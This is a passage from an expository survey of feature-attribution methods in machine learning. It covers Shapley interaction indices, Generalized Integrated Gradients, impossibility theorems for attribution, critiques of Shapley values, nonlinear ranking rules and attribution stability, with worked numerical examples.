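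Shapley-Taylor's additional axiom assigns the effect of a larger group only to groups of the maximum size, so s = 0. Faith-Shap instead requires the numbers to approximate the game as closely as possible. Adding the numbers for a coalition's members and for the pairs inside it gives an estimate of its worth. In this example, every coalition of one or two features is worth 0. Faith-Shap's estimates are −8 for a single feature and 2 · (−8) + 24 = 8 for a pair, while Shapley-Taylor's are 0 and 16. The squared errors add up to 384 for Faith-Shap and 768 for Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap fits the game better, but it gives negative numbers to features that never lower the output.

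The older Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens characterised in 1999, violates completeness instead. Here it assigns 16 to each feature and 24 to each pair, for a total of 120.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn put these methods into one framework by splitting a function into synergy functions, one for each group of features. Synergy functions extend Harsanyi dividends to continuous inputs, and each one is zero whenever any feature in its group is at its baseline value. A linear method is determined by how it distributes each synergy function. For gradient-based methods, it is enough to specify how the method divides monomials and add a continuity condition, as in their later theorem for IG.

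The framework also reveals a weakness of Integrated Hessians. For x₁x₂, it assigns a quarter of the output to each feature and only half to the pair, although the whole effect is joint. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Sum of Powers all assign the whole output to the pair. They differ only in how they treat the effects of groups larger than the maximum size, for which the chosen index has no separate terms.

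### Models with jumps

The output of a decision tree is constant except where a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero or undefined and IG does not work. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) keeps the straight line but treats the jumps separately. Between jumps, it integrates the gradient as usual. At a jump where one feature crosses its threshold, that feature gets the whole change. If several features cross thresholds at the same point, the method divides the change among them using the Shapley value, computed from the model's outputs in the cells around that point.

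Suppose the output is x₁, plus 10 if both features exceed 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). On the way to (2, 3), feature 2 passes 1 first, so the output jumps when feature 1 passes 1. Feature 1 therefore gets the whole 10, and the attributions are (12, 0). On the way to (3, 2), feature 2 passes 1 last, so the attributions are (3, 10). On the way to (2, 2), both features pass 1 together and split the jump equally, which gives (7, 5). Baseline Shapley divides the 10 equally in all three cases.

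Generalized Integrated Gradients also handles combinations of trees and neural networks. If a model is a weighted sum of the two, an analyst can use linearity to explain each part with a different method and add the results. But lenders often convert the final score into a rank, and after this nonlinear step the separate explanations can no longer simply be added. Generalized Integrated Gradients can explain the whole system, including this step, provided the jumps occur at thresholds of individual features.

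Merrill and colleagues claim that their method is the only one that satisfies an extended set of axioms. These include completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, as well as the requirements that changes to the model far from the straight line between the baseline and the input do not affect the attributions, and that swapping the baseline and the input reverses the signs of the attributions.

The printed axioms are inconsistent because symmetry requires equal attributions even when the features have different values. For x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), symmetry requires (2, 2), while completeness, linearity and dummy require (1, 3). The inconsistency can be fixed by limiting symmetry to features with equal baseline and input values, as in the theorem for IG, and adding ASI so that symmetry can still be applied to thresholds in different units. Shapley's theorem then fixes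 the division of each jump. Uniqueness for the smooth part remains unproved, because the proof relies on a claim about path methods and so does not exclude other methods.

### Several outputs

A network may predict several quantities at once, such as a patient's age and metabolic risk. Analysts normally explain each output separately. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that any attribution method satisfying the Shapley axioms must do the same.

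In their setting, the worth of a coalition is a list of m numbers, one for each output, and so is each player's share. The four axioms are worded as before, but their equations now apply to whole lists. Shapley's proof works almost unchanged. In a unanimity game multiplied by a list c, each member of the coalition R again gets c/|R| and everyone else gets zeros, so all shares are zero for any output where c is zero. Additivity extends this to all games, so a player's share of one output never depends on the other outputs.

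A rule that mixes outputs can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and additivity but violate dummy. For example, with two features and two outputs, one such rule starts with the Shapley values for each output separately. It then calculates feature 1's share of output 1 minus feature 2's, adds the difference to feature 1's share of output 2, and subtracts it from feature 2's share of output 2. If feature 1 affects neither output and feature 2 accounts for 4 units of output 1, feature 1 gets −4 for output 2, where dummy requires 0.

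The theorem restricts the explanation, not the model, so the model's outputs may share hidden layers. Biccari and colleagues also prove that if two models' outputs differ by at most ε, their Shapley attributions differ by at most 2ε, provided both use the same data distribution to fill in absent features. This bound helps in comparing a joint model with separate ones.

Joint explanations are still possible if we give up one of the axioms. For example, a doctor might combine several risks into a single weighted score and divide only that score among the features. The result then depends on the weights, which the Shapley axioms do not specify.

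## What the axioms do not guarantee

A method can satisfy all the axioms of a uniqueness theorem and still mislead someone about how a model behaves. Consider two models with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0):

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − x₂)²

F and G both return 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, and IG and baseline Shapley give both functions the attributions (1, 1). But setting x₁ to 0 lowers F from 2 to 1 and raises G from 2 to 3.

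### Models with the same attributions

By linearity, the attributions of G are those of F plus those of the extra term, 2(x₁ − x₂)². IG assigns both features zero for this term because the term's derivatives are zero along the diagonal. The Shapley value also assigns both zero, because it averages over the two orders, and each feature raises the term by 2 when it changes first and lowers it by 2 when it changes last. The null space of a linear rule is the set of functions for which it assigns every feature zero. Adding a nonzero function from this space to a model produces a different model with the same attributions.

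The null space is usually very large. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 worths that can vary freely, and the Shapley value reduces them to n numbers. The null space therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions, which is 1 for two players, 1,013 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The null space of IG, which applies to functions of continuous inputs, has infinitely many dimensions.

Any method that summarises a complex model in n numbers loses information, so its usefulness depends on whether it keeps what the user needs. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is also (1, 1) for both models. It correctly describes the effect of small changes and fails only for larger ones, since lowering x₁ by ε changes G by −ε + 2ε², which is negative only for ε below 1/2.

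### Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods can fail entirely at a common task. The task is to infer, from the attributions at an input x, how the output responds when feature j moves by at most δ. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help (recourse), or an engineer may ask whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark (a spurious feature).

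The paper treats this as a hypothesis test between two possible behaviours near the input, g₀ and g₁, such as a rising and a falling output. A test takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting g₀. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps g₀ when the model follows g₀, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects g₀ when the model follows g₁. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects g₀ with probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear method can exceed this total, on two conditions:

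- Feature j varies continuously around its input value, and the baseline has a positive probability of lying more than δ away from that value.
- The class contains models that follow g₀ or g₁ within δ of the input value and are linear on either side of this range. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such models if g₀ and g₁ are themselves piecewise linear.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It requires only that when a model is a sum of single-variable functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

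The proof needs only models that depend on feature j alone. Completeness then sets the attribution equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The behaviour near the input places no limit on this difference, because the function can bend on the way to the baseline. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and δ is 0.1. The three models below connect the listed values with straight lines:

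| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Attribution | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | rises |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | falls |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −4 | rises |

A and B have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the input. A and C are identical near the input but have different attributions.

None of these attributions is wrong. Model B's output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, but it would be a mistake to read that number as a slope. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. It is not about conflicting axioms, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions.

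The example with F and G shows a different failure, in which a feature's attribution doesn't equal the effect of resetting that feature to its baseline. In G, the Shapley attribution of 1 to x₁ averages a rise of 3, when x₁ changes first, and a fall of 1, when it changes last. Setting x₁ back to its baseline of 0 undoes that fall, so the output rises by 1 instead of falling by 1. The interaction between the features causes this failure, so it can't occur in a model with only one feature.

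### Average cases

A worst-case result does not show how often the problem occurs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. They claim that if the average of Xⁿ over the baselines X is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope at the input have opposite signs with probability between 25% and 50%.

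This claim needs a further condition on the baselines, and it holds whenever they average to zero. For n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the average of X² is 0.64, but the signs differ only about 2% of the time because the baseline is close to the input. If the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8 with equal probability, the average of X² is still 0.64, but the signs differ about 31% of the time.

### Tests against known behaviour

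The paper also tests trained networks, where one can measure the true answer by changing one feature and rerunning the model. It uses five standard tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and abalone ages, and three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and explained their outputs at 20 test inputs. They made 20 copies of each input, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

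For recourse, the correct answer was whether the output was higher on average when the feature rose or when it fell. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for turning attributions into answers and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

SHAP and IG came close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, although they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing. Completeness therefore did not predict accuracy, since the gradient violates it and still did better than SHAP and IG on some tabular data. Similarly, DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance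 but did better than conductance in the earlier test on a digit classifier.

The recourse test may explain part of the result, because it takes a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature raises the output. For the model f(x) = x with baseline 0 and input −1, IG gives −1, although raising x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the feature's change from the baseline would correct the sign. The networks used standardised tables, so a baseline of zero was the mean of the data, and many feature values lay below it. A baseline at each feature's minimum avoids the problem and generally did better in the tests. This does not affect the theorem, which covers every way of reading the attributions.

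The image tests asked about single pixels, ten per picture. They do not show whether attributions can identify larger regions that matter.

### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε within a range of length δ. If such a change exists, the output differs from its original value over a stretch of length at least ε/L, so a random query in the range detects it with probability at least ε/(Lδ), and n queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. The paper's formula uses 2ε instead of ε, which assumes the largest change is not near the end of the range.

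With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, eleven queries detect the change with at least 91% probability and never give a false alarm if the output is constant. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. For ten pixels, the paper estimates about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. It describes finding an efficient method with such guarantees as an open problem.

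### Later results on simple and complex models

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution fails for much simpler functions than Bilodeau and colleagues consider, including functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that assign numbers to groups of features instead of individual features. The contrast with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is smaller than the paper suggests, since models A, B and C above have only one variable and at most one bend.

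*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to methods that do not satisfy completeness. It starts with a set of functions that the model could be. Learning the model's output at one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

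By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients become informative if the function is assumed to have low gradients and curvature, and SHAP does if the trees are assumed to be shallow. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of a model along with the explanation, or show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that current methods would otherwise meet the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

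The gradient is guaranteed to detect sensitivity to small enough changes only if there is a limit on how fast the model's slope can change. Without that limit, for any fixed range around the input, a model can be flat at the input and change sharply a little further away. These results therefore also correct the claim by Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient can always detect such sensitivity.

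Such a limit also means that IG gives information about the slope at the input. Suppose the partial derivative in feature i changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the baseline is at distance d from the input. IG's attribution per unit of change in feature i is the average of this derivative along the line, so it lies within Ld/2 of the slope at the input. A nearby baseline therefore makes the attributions a better guide to local behaviour, but they then explain only the effect of a small change in the input.

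### Shapley values as importance measures

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) objects to using Shapley values to show which features are important. It traces part of the problem to additivity, which Osborne and Rubinstein call "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their game theory textbook.

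Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity makes sense for additive models. For 10x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), where the features are independent with mean zero, the Shapley value gives (10, 1). A rule that drops additivity could divide the total of 11 equally, which would not reflect the features' coefficients. But for a product of independent features with mean zero, the Shapley value also divides the output equally, even if one feature has a much larger value than the others. Kumar and colleagues consider this equal split just as uninformative.

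Attributions can also mislead a person who uses them as advice. In one example, the score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution, and a person has x = 1. The average score is 0 and the person's score is 2, so x gets an attribution of 2. Raising x would lower the score, which is already at its maximum, but the person may conclude from the positive attribution that raising x would help.

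Duplicating a feature can also change the attributions of other features when absent features take their conditional expectations. Let A and B be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the model return AB. At (1, 1), each gets 0.375. If the dataset also contains C, an exact copy of B, then A gets about 0.417 while B and C get about 0.167 each. Two auditors can therefore reach different figures for the same model if only one counts C as a feature. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an axiom for redundant features, called redundancy-collapse consistency, and proves that exact Shapley explanations do not satisfy it in general.

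Replacing absent features independently of the others has a different weakness, because it can create unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that a SHAP algorithm uses. SHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

The paper also cites studies of users. In one, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it when deciding whether a model was ready for use. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

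Two later papers call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions (whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1) for which an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

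The Shapley value can give nonzero credit to an irrelevant feature. For the function "x₁ or x₂" at (1, 0), x₂ is irrelevant because x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 3/4, and the Shapley value gives 3/8 to x₁ and −1/8 to x₂.

### A defence of the Shapley value

The best defence of the Shapley value is that it divides the difference between an output and a reference value, while many of these examples concern a different question. The person with x = 1 scores 2 more than average because of x, whatever would happen if x rose. In the logical example, learning that x₂ = 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, so a negative share for x₂ is reasonable even though x₁ = 1 guarantees the output.

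Splitting a product equally among its factors is also defensible. One feature can have the value 100 and another 0.1 only because of the units chosen, and affine scale invariance requires that attributions not depend on units. One can still compare features by how unusual their values are, for example in standard deviations from the mean, but the Shapley value does not measure that.

For additive models, the Shapley value also measures the effect of removing a feature. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP recovers the terms of such models. With a fixed baseline, the attribution of feature i is then exactly the amount by which the output falls when that feature returns to its baseline value. With interactions, the two numbers can differ, as they do for G. Computing the removal effects alongside the attributions takes only n extra runs of the model for n features, and a large gap between the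 two shows that the attributions should not be read as effects. This defence supports using Shapley values in settings where they have a clear interpretation, a narrower use that Kumar and colleagues also allow.

### Ranking features without linearity

Many users need only a ranking of the players. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates rankings by the inclusion AUC, which is the sum of the coalition's worth after each step as players are added one at a time in ranked order. With a good ranking, the coalition reaches a high worth early.

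One theorem states that, for three or more players, the possible rankings can be divided into at least two groups so that, for any game and any group, some change to the game keeps every Shapley value the same but puts all the best rankings in that group. For example, suppose three players contribute 3, 2 and 1 to every coalition, and a ranking's score is the sum of the coalitions' worths as players join in that order. The best ranking is 1, 2, 3, with a score of 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. Reducing the worth of {1} and of {2, 3} by 2 each leaves the Shapley values at (3, 2, 1), but the ranking 1, 2, 3 then scores 12 and the ranking 2, 1, 3 is best with 13.

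The effect is limited with three players. The score of an order i, j, k exceeds that of its reverse by 2(φᵢ − φₖ), so a ranking by Shapley value can never do worse than its exact reverse. With four players, it can be the worst of all rankings. Li and colleagues found two games, U and U′, by random search:

| Game | Order by Shapley value | Its score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
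| U′ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| U + U′ | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives the best ranking for each game separately but the worst of all 24 rankings for their sum. The worths in these games vary sharply from one coalition to the next, so the example shows that this result is possible but not that it is typical.

Li and colleagues instead approximate the game with an additive one. They choose a constant b and a number for each player so that b plus the members' numbers comes as close as possible to the worth of every coalition. The "p-norm" method minimises the sum of the pth powers of the errors, so a larger p puts more weight on the largest errors. The ∞-norm method minimises the largest error and, if several solutions are equally good, takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. For p > 1, including ∞, these methods satisfy the axioms on null and interchangeable players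 and give no negative number to a player who never lowers a coalition's worth. They drop efficiency, which has no effect on a ranking. With more than two players, only the p = 2 method, which gives the Banzhaf value, is linear.

In the earlier three-player example, where the Shapley value is (6.5, 4.5, 1), the ∞-norm method gives (7, 5, 0) with b = −1.5, and every coalition's error is 1.5. Player 3 gets zero despite raising the worth of {1, 2} from 9 to 12, so the method reflects player 3's contribution poorly, even though it ranks the players in the same order as the Shapley value.

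Li and colleagues tested the methods on models made of five decision trees each, with 12 datasets and 100 inputs per dataset. They compared five of their own methods and an older non-linear rule, the egalitarian least core, with the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, a family of semivalues that includes the Shapley value. The table shows the average inclusion AUC for five of the datasets:

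| Dataset | 5-norm | Best non-linear | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jannis | 27.27 | 27.27 | 24.53 | 24.21 |
| letter | 2.48 | 2.59 | 1.85 | 1.44 |
| superconduct | 31.67 | 31.95 | 31.58 | 31.64 |
| credit | 3.29 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| spambase | 26.74 | 26.74 | 26.67 | 26.83 |

A non-linear method had the highest score on 10 of the 12 datasets, although on two of these it was the older least-core rule. Many of the differences were small, and picking the best method after seeing the scores can bias the comparison between linear and non-linear methods. A single method, the 5-norm, beat all the linear methods on eight datasets.

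These results support dropping linearity when the aim is a ranking with a high inclusion AUC. They do not show that attributions that violate linearity divide an output among the features more accurately. The score also depends on how the game fills in absent features, which raises the same problems as choosing a baseline.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

None of the usual axioms for IG requires similar inputs to receive similar attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues study this property using Lipschitz continuity, which limits the change in attributions to at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

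IG can fail this condition for networks with ReLU or max layers. Take F(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0), and compare two inputs on either side of the diagonal:

| Input | Output | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | (−1, 1.01) | (0, 0.01) |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | (1, −0.99) | (0.01, 0) |

The output is the same, but each IG attribution changes by 2, no matter how close the inputs are. The baseline Shapley attributions barely change. In general, if F changes by at most K per unit of distance, each baseline Shapley attribution changes by at most 2K per unit, because it averages differences between two values of F.

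For smooth models, Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound on how fast IG's attributions can change with the input. Let M be the largest absolute slope in feature i and w the width of that feature's range, and suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then feature i's attribution changes by at most M + wL/2 per unit of change in the input. The first term comes from the change in xᵢ itself. The second comes from the shift in the path, which grows from zero at the baseline to the full change at the input, so it averages half that change.

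Smoothing a ReLU network makes this bound apply, but the bound may be too large to be useful. The slope of softplus changes at a rate of up to α/4, and closely approximating ReLU requires a large α, so L can be very large.

The jump occurs only if the straight line runs along a kink, so the baseline must lie on the kink too. In a ReLU network with biases, this is a special case. In one without biases, with a zero baseline, the jump occurs whenever the input lies on a kink, because IG then equals gradient times input and jumps wherever the gradient does.

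A jump in the attributions can be correct. In the example, the effect of raising x₁ switches from lowering the output to raising it when x₁ passes x₂. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that continuous attribution methods can fail to give correct recourse advice near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches.

Rankings can also be unstable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports how often the order of two such features flips under two versions of SHAP, which it calls marginal and interventional. When the features had equal effects, the flip rate was close to 50% for both versions at every level of correlation. When the effects differed by 0.10, the rate was 47.9% for the marginal version and 33.7% for the interventional one. The paper concludes that switching versions brings no advantage, although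 the interventional rate was clearly lower when the effects differed. It also cautions that its software only approximates the causal version of SHAP.
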